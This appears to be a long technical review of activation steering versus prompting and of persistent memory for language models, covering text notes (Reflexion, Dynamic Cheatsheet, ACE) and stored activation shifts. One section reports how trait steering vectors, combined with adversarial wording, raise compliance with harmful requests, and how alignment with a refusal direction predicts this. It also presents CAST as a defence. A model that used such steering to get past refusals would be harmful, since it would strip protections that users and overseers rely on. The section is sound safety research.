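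Prompts also carried over better to other languages. Yang and colleagues built the interventions from English examples and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the written prompt kept all of its gain in the AxBench score, A-PSR kept 92% and the difference-of-means vector 46%. Most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but their replies became less relevant, which a check for the concept alone would miss. The gaps were smaller on the 9B model, where the three kept 95%, 96% and 88%.

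### A learned flow in place of a fixed vector

Jin and colleagues argue that steering has lost to prompting because most methods apply one simple change, in a single step, to every token. Their alternative, FLAS, trains a small transformer block to read a description of the concept and the current activations, and to output the direction in which each activation should move. It repeats this several times:

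h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) × u(h(k), kT/N, c)

Here h(k) is the activation after k steps, c is the description, u gives the learned direction and N is the number of steps, normally three. The total "flow time" T acts as the steering strength. If u always returned the same vector, the steps together would add T times that vector to the activation, which is ordinary steering. In FLAS, the direction can change between steps and between tokens.

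The language model stays frozen, but the added block is large, with 98 million trained weights for Gemma 2 2B and 255 million for the 9B model. Jin and colleagues trained the block on about 16,000 concepts. Because it takes text descriptions as input, it can also steer towards a concept it wasn't trained on, which a fixed vector can't do.

On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model, against 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the 9B model, against 1.091. The lead on the 2B model is clear, since the 95% confidence interval for FLAS runs from 0.968 to 1.060. The lead on the 9B model is 0.022, less than half the margin of error on the 2B score. If the 9B scores are about as uncertain, the two methods are practically tied on the larger model.

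The reason FLAS beats prompting is also less certain than the result itself. A single-step version of FLAS scored 0.837 on the 2B model, worse than with three steps but still better than prompting. Training on many concepts seems to matter at least as much as the curved path that multiple steps allow, because FLAS overtook prompting only between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

This complicates the comparison with SteerScope, in which FLAS did not dominate prompting. Yang and colleagues trained and tested FLAS on the same 500 concepts. In Jin and colleagues' own results, FLAS scored below prompting when trained on so few concepts, so SteerScope doesn't refute their claim about unseen concepts. But that claim rests on the three AxBench scores, which don't measure knowledge, mathematics or safety. A fair test would run the version of FLAS trained on 16,000 concepts through all eleven side-effect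 measures.

### Accuracy and coherence on Llama 8B and 70B

The Gemma comparisons stop at nine billion parameters. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. The tool generates examples with and without a requested behaviour, finds the features that separate them and sets those features to new values.

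The models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning while showing one of 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality or empathy. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
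| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Prompting left accuracy and coherence intact, while Auto Steer reduced both considerably. However, the prompt also changed the behaviour very little, by 0.20 points on the 8B model and only 0.02 on the 70B model. The study therefore compares a weak intervention with a strong one. Because it tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, it can't show that prompting would reduce accuracy and coherence less for the same change in behaviour. SteerScope is more informative on this point because it measures side effects over a range of strengths.

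The averages also combine very different cases. On the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, but steering towards humour reduced it to 32.2%. Steering towards an educational style reduced it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Some of this loss may come from broken formatting, because a reply without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

Auto Steer reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points at 70B and 17.8 at 8B, compared with the unsteered models, for similar gains in behaviour (0.48 and 0.56). This is consistent with larger models tolerating steering better, but the two models come from different Llama releases. Sprejer and colleagues also acknowledge that the default steering strength could explain the difference. It may have been weaker relative to the larger model's activations.

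### Control over exact wording

Whether steering can match prompting also depends on how specific the request is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by requesting the same quality at three levels of detail. For redundancy, the most general request is to be more repetitive, the next is to paraphrase each statement immediately, and the most specific is to include the string "(i.e.,". Their benchmark, SteerEval, has eight concepts at each level for personality, sentiment and language features. A judge model scores concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the harmonic mean again combines the scores.

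Averaging these scores over the three domains and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) gives:

| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For general aims, steering was about as good as a prompt without examples. It fell slightly behind when the request specified a manner of expression, and far behind when it specified exact wording. On exact wording, the difference-of-means vector was hardly better than no steering, probably because a fixed vector pushes every token the same way, whereas a string such as "(i.e.," has to appear at one suitable point. Training the vector helped, especially on Gemma, but steering still did much worse than prompting.

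Part of the gap between steering and prompting on AxBench may therefore come from the benchmark's concepts. These are descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, which Xu and colleagues say are often fine-grained. A steering vector seems better suited to a broad tendency than to a precise instruction. Even for broad tendencies, adding three worked examples raised the prompt's average to 3.14, which left prompting with a small advantage.

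### Compliance with harmful requests

Steering with a vector for a trait unrelated to safety can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points when they sent the requests as written. When they added adversarial wording meant to overcome refusals, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and in one case by 57. Other vectors reduced compliance by up to 50 points. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more compliant, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less so.

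The trait's meaning is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety, and the vector's direction is a better one. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each steering vector, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. For one type of adversarial wording, vectors that pointed away from refusal raised compliance the most. The correlation between cosine similarity and the change in compliance was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but the relationship was absent in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

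The relationship between cosine similarity and compliance was also steeper in larger Qwen models. A similarity of −0.1 corresponded to about 13 extra percentage points of compliance per unit of steering strength at 7B, and about 19 at 32B. Li and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity in larger models. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the steeper slope may partly reflect longer vectors.

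Ordinary capability tests can't detect this problem. The three benchmarks behind Raj's capability limit contain no harmful requests, so a setting could stay within the limit even if it badly weakened the model's refusals. A composite score can also hide the change. If compliance with harmful requests rises by 33 points and nothing else changes, SteerScope's composite rises by only 0.03.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that removing the refusal direction from the steering vector before using it helps only modestly, because refusal depends on more than one direction. Their method, CAST, instead learns which direction r to remove. It applies the removal formula from the first section once, to the steering vector rather than to every activation, and then restores the vector to its original length.

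An optimiser searches for an r that keeps the probability of refusal words on harmful prompts at least as high as in the unsteered model. The search has two constraints: the model's output on prompts about the trait must stay close to what the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless prompts must not increase. The optimiser gives a constraint more weight whenever the current r violates it. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one Llama vector, the rate of false refusals rose by 50 percentage points.

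They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness at a strength of 1. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of adversarial wording.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed | Steered, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
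| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The worst combination of trait and wording produced much higher compliance than these averages. For Llama, the highest compliance rate was 4.7% without steering, 51.2% with it and 8.3% after CAST. Steering increased compliance with plain requests by less, 0.6, 1.4 and 8.0 percentage points in the three models, and CAST reduced each increase to below 1 point.

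On average, the corrected vectors produced 105% of the original intended change in behaviour on Qwen2.5 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5 14B. The improvement also held for three kinds of adversarial wording not used in the optimisation. False refusals on deliberately borderline prompts rose to at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate.

However, the correction does not transfer well between traits. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for their three main traits and removed that average from a sycophancy vector for Qwen2.5 7B. The original vector had raised compliance by 10.6 points, and the altered one still raised it by 4.7. Each new vector therefore seems to need its own optimisation, which takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for a 7B or 8B model.

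## Text notes that a frozen model rewrites after each task

The written prompts in the Gemma comparison stayed the same from one task to the next, but a prompt can also hold notes that the model writes for itself. After each task, the model receives feedback and writes a lesson, which it reads when it attempts later tasks. These notes are a form of persistent state and contain everything the model gains from experience.

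*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits this loop between three components. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score and the record of the attempt into written advice. The software adds the advice to the Actor's prompt, usually keeping only the last one to three pieces, and lets the Actor try again. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, one Evaluator was a simple rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. An agent that restarted without written advice stopped improving after six or seven trials.

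On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, retrying without written notes never corrected a wrong answer. Notes reflecting on the failed attempt also raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model only the attempt itself. However, a grader compared each answer with the correct one, so the model always knew when to try again. The notes also only had to help with the task that produced them, while notes meant for different tasks have to apply more generally.

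### One note from failure to reuse

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, carry lessons from one question to the next. For question x(i) and notes M(i), the same model acts first as a generator (Gen) and then as a curator (Cur):

y(i) = Gen(x(i), M(i))

M(i+1) = Cur(M(i), x(i), y(i))

The generator answers the question with the notes in its prompt. The curator then reads the old notes, the question and the answer, and writes a complete new set of notes. Its instructions tell it to save methods that seem correct and reusable, fix or delete faulty ones, and keep the text compact. It is not given the correct answer, so the model has to judge its own work.

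The Game of 24 asks for an expression equal to 24 that uses four given numbers once each. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). With a plain prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved only 10 of 100 puzzles, mostly by trial and error. When it kept notes, it solved 99. It discovered early on that a Python script could try every combination. There are at most 7,680 of them (24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), which a computer can check almost instantly. The curator saved the script in the notes, and the generator ran it for later puzzles.

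The puzzle suits this method unusually well because one script solves every case and can check its own result, so the model doesn't need an answer key. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a script, so its notes never contained a general method, and its score rose only from 12 to 14.

The 99 comes from a second version of the system, which changes the order of the steps. It retrieves the three most similar earlier questions with the model's answers, uses them to update the notes, and then answers the new question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both versions and three simpler conditions. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

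| Benchmark and model | Plain prompt | Longer instructions | Similar past answers | Notes | Notes and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Claude | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2020–24, Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
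| MMLU-Pro Engineering, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |

Every condition except the plain prompt includes longer instructions that encourage the model to write and run code. These instructions account for much of the improvement in mathematics. Of the 133 questions from AIME 2020–24, Claude answered 9 correctly with the plain prompt, 40 with the longer instructions alone, 52 with similar past answers pasted in, and 54 with notes. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence for notes, because the instructions barely helped Claude there. Notes lowered GPT-4o's engineering score by 9 points. Answers with notes also used more tokens, with Claude averaging 1,831 on AIME 2024 questions instead of 370.

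### Detail lost in repeated rewriting

Because the curator rewrites all the notes every time, one bad rewrite can destroy everything the model has collected. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed this when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

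Suzgun and colleagues had already noticed a likely contributing cause. Language models read long texts better than they write them, and the curator sometimes wrote a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of repeating the content. The next request receives only what the curator wrote, so the notes that the remark refers to are lost.

Rewriting can also change a note's meaning without shortening it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed notes through repeated rewriting and found growing errors about the timing and certainty of events. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. When the researchers replaced a correct note with a distorted one and kept the rest of the prompt the same, failures rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in three model families, about as much as when they deleted a note needed to answer the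 question.

Rewriting also reduces accuracy more when the input contains errors. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory every night and lost about 8 points of accuracy overnight when the input was clean. It lost 14 points when random text corrupted 40% of the input, and 21 points when plausible wrong details did. The model could apparently recognise random text as damage, since its notes marked 112 passages as corrupted in one run with random text but only one in a run with wrong details.

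### Adding small items instead

Zhang and colleagues' own system, ACE, keeps its notes as a "playbook" of separate items instead of rewriting them as a whole. Each item has an identifier, a short text, and counters for how often it helped or harmed. ACE also separates diagnosing an attempt from updating the notes.

The researchers wrote an example of one update into the system's instructions. The task is to add up the money a user has sent to roommates since January. The Generator, which attempts the task, searches payment descriptions for words like "rent" and gets 79 instead of 1,068. The Reflector reads the attempt and the failed test, and concludes that the code should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. It also labels existing playbook items as helpful, harmful or neutral for this attempt. The Curator compares the diagnosis with the playbook and writes only what is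 missing, which here is a rule to identify people through the contacts app and never through payment descriptions. Ordinary software gives the rule an identifier and appends it to the playbook. The rule is then in the prompt for later tasks, such as splitting a bill with roommates.

The software also merges items with nearly the same meaning. Once the playbook reaches a length limit, the software removes older or less useful items, and it can filter out those with a record of causing harm. The Curator's instructions allow it only to add items, which protects good items from careless rewriting but leaves a wrong rule in place until the software removes it.

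To test the itemised edits, Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on the easier AppWorld test set with and without them, using the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent averaged 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% when the model rewrote the playbook in full, and 70.3% with itemised edits. Most of ACE's gain in this test therefore came from how it stored the lessons.

### Runs with and without correct answers

ACE can build its playbook from training tasks before the test, or update it during the test, answering each question before learning from it. Across all of AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without notes. Building the playbook beforehand raised this to 59.4% when the Reflector was given correct solutions and to 57.2% when it wasn't. In the runs without correct solutions, the agent still got feedback from whether its code ran or produced an error.

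When updating their notes during the test, also without correct solutions, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%. ACE had a warm-up on training tasks, and without it scored 56.1%, which reduces its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

Feedback mattered more in finance. In FiNER, the model labels numbers and other terms in financial reports with one of 139 categories, and in Formula, it computes financial quantities. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy in percent.

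| Method | Correct answers shown afterwards | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, built before the test | Yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, built before the test | No | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, updated during the test | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, updated during the test | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |

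Without the correct answers, ACE lost nearly all of its gain on FiNER when it built the playbook beforehand, and scored below the model without notes when it updated the playbook during the test. A wrong category looks much like a right one, so the model learns little unless someone tells it whether it chose correctly. On Formula, ACE still gained at least 11 points without the answers, perhaps because a model can partly check a calculation by redoing it.

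With other models, ACE gained accuracy on FiNER even without answers, by 1.7 points with GPT-5.1 and 3.9 points with GPT-OSS-120B. Dynamic Cheatsheet without answers lost between 2.4 and 10.8 points on FiNER with all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Wrong and outdated lessons

A few bad notes among many good ones do limited damage. Zhang and colleagues replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice. On FiNER, where normal ACE scored 78.3%, one harmful reflection in every five steps lowered accuracy to 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% scored without notes only when every reflection was harmful, and it was then 66.7%. But these errors were introduced deliberately at fixed intervals. A model that misunderstands something may write the same wrong lesson repeatedly, and the good notes may then never outnumber the bad.

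*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how such an error can persist. An agent may act on a wrong note, which the paper calls propagation. If the agent then writes a new lesson based on that attempt, the error can enter the new note too, which the paper calls reproduction. Deleting the original note would then no longer remove the error. According to *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Ye and colleagues found that two note-keeping methods gave quite different results from run to run and when the task order changed, and that mistakes by the evaluator produced false notes.

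A lesson that is right for one task can also be wrong for others. Another rule in ACE's instructions is to keep requesting pages of results until none are left. This works in AppWorld, but the program would never stop if a service kept returning its last page. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that improving the task a lesson came from is not enough reason to save the lesson. It proposes first testing each lesson on other tasks, both similar ones and ones where the lesson might not apply. Some harmful lessons became usable after the researchers added a condition for applying them.

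Even a well-tested lesson can go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where a tool had changed since the agent last used it. The outdated experience lowered the success rate by 54 percentage points when it came from the agent's own earlier work, but by only 11 when the researchers wrote the history and included a step that checked the result. Agents given the hand-written history copied this step, checking after their first action in 84% of runs, compared with 30% when they had their own history. Tests that supply carefully written histories can therefore make memory look much safer than it is. The result also suggests that storing the habit of checking along with the lesson would be an easy precaution.

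### What weaker models gain

Keeping notes requires a model to solve some tasks correctly, recognise which attempts were good, and apply the lessons later. A weaker model can fail at any of these steps. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 with a plain prompt and 13.3% with notes and retrieval. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 10.0% to 36.7% with notes, but the longer instructions alone had raised its score to 26.7%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the notes added three correct answers beyond the gain from the instructions.

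Suzgun and colleagues also found little or inconsistent benefit for DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, models trained to reason at length before answering, so weakness at mathematics isn't the only obstacle. They blame the models' limited ability to produce reliable strategies, but they also report that the solutions were far too wordy. Wordiness seems the more plausible explanation for models of this kind.

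ACE showed a similar pattern, though its gains were more consistent. With correct answers and a playbook built in advance, it improved Llama 3.3 70B by 2.4 points on FiNER, DeepSeek-V3.1 by 7.6 and GPT-5.1 by 7.5. On AppWorld, the same procedure improved GPT-OSS-120B by 5.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 17.0.

Diagnosing mistakes may take less ability than solving the task. When DeepSeek-V3.1 attempted the FiNER questions and edited the playbook, accuracy was 76.6% with GPT-OSS-120B as Reflector, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. But GPT-OSS-120B is only about four points worse than DeepSeek-V3.1 at FiNER, and the Reflector had the correct answers, so the test can't show how well a much smaller model would diagnose mistakes without them.

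### Notes written by one model and read by another

A steering vector from one model usually has to be mapped before another model can use it, but any language model can read text. A large model could therefore write notes for a small, cheap one to use. Suzgun and colleagues tried this and got mixed results, because the smaller models could not always interpret or apply the strategies in the notes.

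Tests from 2026 are more encouraging, with some exceptions. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) took lessons about prescribing from a 120-billion-parameter model and put them unchanged in the prompt of a 20-billion-parameter model. These lessons mostly worked better than those the smaller model had learned itself, apart from a small drop at the first visit in one group of patients.

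In *MemCollab* (2026), notes drawn only from a 32B agent's work made a 7B agent worse at MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers then built notes by comparing the two models' attempts, to keep reasoning that both could use and filter out habits specific to one. These notes raised the 7B agent's score from 52.2% to 67.0%. A larger model's advice may depend on skills that the smaller one lacks, and comparing their attempts may reveal this.

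A weaker model's notes can also help a stronger one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) exchanged notes between Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude's notes, compared with 17.0% with its own. Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 11.9 points for the gain. Each model's notes helped the other because the two models solve different tasks. On tasks that the model reading the notes never solved alone, but the model writing them had solved while building them, the reader succeeded about 31% of the time in one direction and 32% in the other, though the second figure comes from only seven tasks. Because the writer had already solved these tasks, its notes may partly contain their solutions, and gains on new tasks could be smaller.

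In *ExpSeek* (2026), a 4B model read stored experience and advised a 32B web agent as it worked, which raised the agent's scores on two benchmarks by 5.2 and 9.7 points. Some of this gain may come from the adviser itself, because it could still give useful guidance without the stored experience. When 8B and 32B agents used each other's stored experience, it still helped, but how much it helped depended partly on which model had produced it.

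Whether a model does best with its own notes seems to depend on how good those notes are. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents based on GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2 improved when they read one another's notes, but improved more with their own. Mistral was an exception, probably because it solved so few tasks that it had little to write down. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected transcripts of one speech dataset better with its own notes than with notes from a MiniMax model, but on another dataset its own notes led it to change too much.

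How well notes transfer may depend more on the tasks they come from than on the model that wrote them. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested notes that help an agent recognise questions it cannot answer. Notes from a different model often still worked better than no notes, but notes from a different dataset were much less dependable.

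## Activation changes stored in one session and replayed in another

Written notes take up space in the prompt, and a model can read a note without acting on it. An alternative is to record how an experience changed the model's activations and add that change back in a later session. The stored vectors persist between sessions, as notes do, but they are added to the residual stream, so the later prompt doesn't have to mention the experience. Two studies from 2026 use this method, one to store skills that an agent learned from its own attempts at tasks and the other to store facts and preferences that a user mentioned in conversation.

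### Vectors from an agent's successes and failures

In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt each training task 16 times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ. Where some attempts succeed and others fail, their method, NPM, pairs a success with a failure and records the activation at the last token of each. Hard tasks may have no successes, so NPM also compares steps within a single failed attempt. Simple rules mark a step as bad if the agent got stuck repeating a command or the environment rejected the command. These rules can't detect a mistake that causes no error message, such as a sensible-looking search for the wrong product. NPM then averages the activations over the steps marked bad and, separately, over the rest.

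When a new task arrives, a text search finds the eight most similar training tasks. If successful attempts at these tasks were unusually long (over 1.5 times the benchmark's average), NPM uses the contrasts between steps, because long tasks tend to fail through loops and local errors. Otherwise it uses the contrasts between whole attempts. From the retrieved pairs it extracts the main direction along which the activations vary, their first principal component, and adds this at three middle-to-late layers:

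h' = h + α v(q)

Here q is the task, so the vector v(q) differs between tasks but stays the same throughout one attempt. NPM tries several steering strengths and keeps the largest one that leaves the next-token probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones. This check doesn't measure whether the model loses any ability.

Before NPM, *ELICIT* (2024) described a library of vectors for different tasks, with a retrieval module that applies one only when it is likely to help. NPM differs by building its library from an agent's own successes and failures.

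### Skills compared with written instructions

Zhao and colleagues tested NPM on ALFWorld and three other simulated environments: WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and BabyAI (moving objects around a grid). The table shows each model's average score over the four. The score is the success rate for ALFWorld and the average reward for the others, both on a scale up to 100.

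| Method | MiniCPM3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Fixed vector, contrastive activation addition | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Fixed vector, mass-mean | 24.7 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Written insights | 28.5 | 29.9 | 31.8 |
| NPM | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| NPM and workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

NPM raised the average score by 3 to 6 points, slightly more than general written advice did. Workflows, which spell out the steps of a task, raised it by 6 to 10 points. For both Qwen3 models, about three-quarters of NPM's gain came from ALFWorld, and scores in the other environments changed little. Workflows lowered scores only in BabyAI, where both Qwen3 models did worse with them and slightly better with NPM.

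The fixed vectors, which average over a whole dataset, did much worse than NPM. This suggests that a vector has to match the task, although NPM also extracts its direction differently. An analysis of the vectors' contents also supports this interpretation. Components linked to specific actions, such as putting an object in its place, were strongest when NPM combined a moderate number of retrieved examples and weaker when it added less relevant ones.

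Combining NPM with workflows gave the best average for all three models. On ALFWorld, it raised Qwen3 8B's success rate from 62.7% to 66.4%, or five more of the 134 tasks. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, so this difference could be due to chance, but the average improved for all three.

One example the researchers selected shows how steering might help where text fails, though it is only a single case. The agent has to put two CDs in a safe but can carry only one at a time. With a written workflow, it tried to pick up the second CD, didn't notice that the action had failed, and then kept trying to put down a CD it wasn't holding. The steered agent made the same mistake at first, but after putting the first CD in the safe, it went back for the second.

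NPM takes up no room in the prompt, but its total running time is almost the same as textual memory's (293 and 294 milliseconds). It needs only 45 kilobytes per stored attempt for Qwen3 4B, and reading the prompt took 71 milliseconds, compared with 280 for textual memory. The totals also include retrieval and the time NPM needs to build the vector and test strengths.

### A memory for what a user said

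Zhao and colleagues left facts and user preferences to text. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tests whether activations could hold these too, using Qwen3.5 2B and 9B. Jumle pre-registered the study, fixing the claims and the rules for judging them before running it. It covers 41 statements, each with its own memory: 12 facts, 15 broad leanings such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, and 6 specific preferences or circumstances such as a favourite genre or a home country.

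To store "I can't stand jazz music", the model processes an ordinary follow-up such as "I want to discover some new music" twice, once after the statement and once after some reference text or nothing. The stored shift is the weighted average difference between the two runs:

Δ = sum over t of w(t) × [h_with(t) − h_ref(t)]

The sum is over the follow-up's tokens. The weights w(t) add up to one and are larger where the model is less certain about the next token. When the fact is "My dog's name is Pepper", the second run contains only the follow-up, so the shift includes everything the fact added.

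The memory also needs to know when to use the shift. It therefore computes a key from the follow-up alone:

k = normalise(average over t of Wᵀ(h(t) − μ))

Here μ is the average activation on 100 generic prompts and their continuations, and W rescales the activations so that features common to all text don't dominate the comparison. The key for the jazz statement describes a conversation about finding music, without mentioning jazz.

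A matrix M links keys to shifts. Starting from zero, each new pair changes it by

M ← M + (Δ − Mk)kᵀ

Because k has length 1, multiplying the new M by k gives exactly Δ. Three hand-written follow-ups provide three such pairs for each statement.

In a later session, the user might ask what to listen to while cooking dinner. The software computes a key q from the user's text in the same way and compares it with the stored keys. A gate g equals 1 if the best cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the similarities on the generic prompts. The activation then becomes

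h' = h + α g M q

When only one pair is stored, Mq equals Δ times the similarity between k and q, so a similarity of 0.8 recalls 80% of the shift. The software adds the recalled shift at layers 20, 21 and 23 of the 2B model's 24 layers, and at the same relative depths in the 9B model.

The gate mostly kept the memory from affecting replies to unrelated prompts. At a strength of 2, 98.4% of the 2B model's replies to these prompts and 98.2% of the 9B model's matched the replies without memory token for token. With the gate forced open, only 5.7% and 10.1% matched. But a real assistant would need many memories, and each gate opened on about 4% of unrelated prompts. If 50 memories had separate gates that opened independently, at least one would open on more than 80% of such prompts. The gates' errors would probably overlap, which would lower this figure, but Jumle did not test memories together.

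### Why a stored shift might lose information

When a statement is in the prompt, attention computes its effect afresh for each question. The dog's name should make "Pepper" more likely after "What's my dog's name?", "Yes" more likely after "Is my dog called Pepper?", and "No" more likely after "Is my dog called Max?". Let E(x) be the change that the statement causes in the activations for question x. It has two parts:

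E(x) = average of E + [E(x) − average of E]

Jumle argues that a stored shift keeps only the average, so it loses whatever depends on the question. The fact that someone is vegetarian survives reasonably well because it pushes replies to most food questions the same way. A dog's name does not, because most of its value lies in the part that depends on the question.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that a transformer block can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly if its weights receive a separate correction for each token. If a single vector has to replace all the corrections to the block's output, their mean gives the smallest squared error. A better estimate of the fixed vector therefore wouldn't remove the error that comes from using the same correction for every token, at least as measured by squared error.

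Jumle's memory holds more than one vector. The product Mq mixes three shifts according to how well the user's text matches each key. However, three examples allow little variation, and the mixture depends on the user's text, so it stays the same while the model writes its reply and can't supply "Pepper" at one word and nothing at the next.

### What happened to Pepper

Jumle's main test for facts used prompts that need a fact without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister. A judge model counted a reply as clean use if it was coherent and treated the stored value as a fact about the user. The best clean-use rates were 15% for the 2B model and 12% for the 9B model, both at a strength of 1. With the fact in the prompt, the rates were 96% and 98%.

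Strengthening the activation change made the models produce the word but not a usable reply. At a strength of 2, 89% of the 2B model's replies and 86% of the 9B model's contained the fact without using it cleanly, mostly because they repeated it in a loop. When asked for the dog's name, the model began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and continued that way. At lower strengths, it usually answered that it didn't know.

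To see what the memory contained, Jumle applied the model's output matrix to the stored shift at each layer and ranked the vocabulary by the resulting scores. Halfway through the network, the word from the stored fact had a median rank of about 70,000 out of 248,000 tokens. It reached the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers. The memory had stored an instruction to say "Pepper" but no information about where the word belonged.

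Yes/no questions tested whether the model could reason from the fact. Without the memory, both models answered "No" to everything and scored 50%. With the fact in the prompt, they scored 94%. The memory did not improve the score at any strength. In the 9B model, it made "Yes" more likely for both correct and incorrect names, as expected from a push that does not depend on the question. In the 2B model at a strength of 2, it lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. This technically contradicted the pre-registered claim that the memory would not affect accuracy, but it is not evidence that the model could use the fact.

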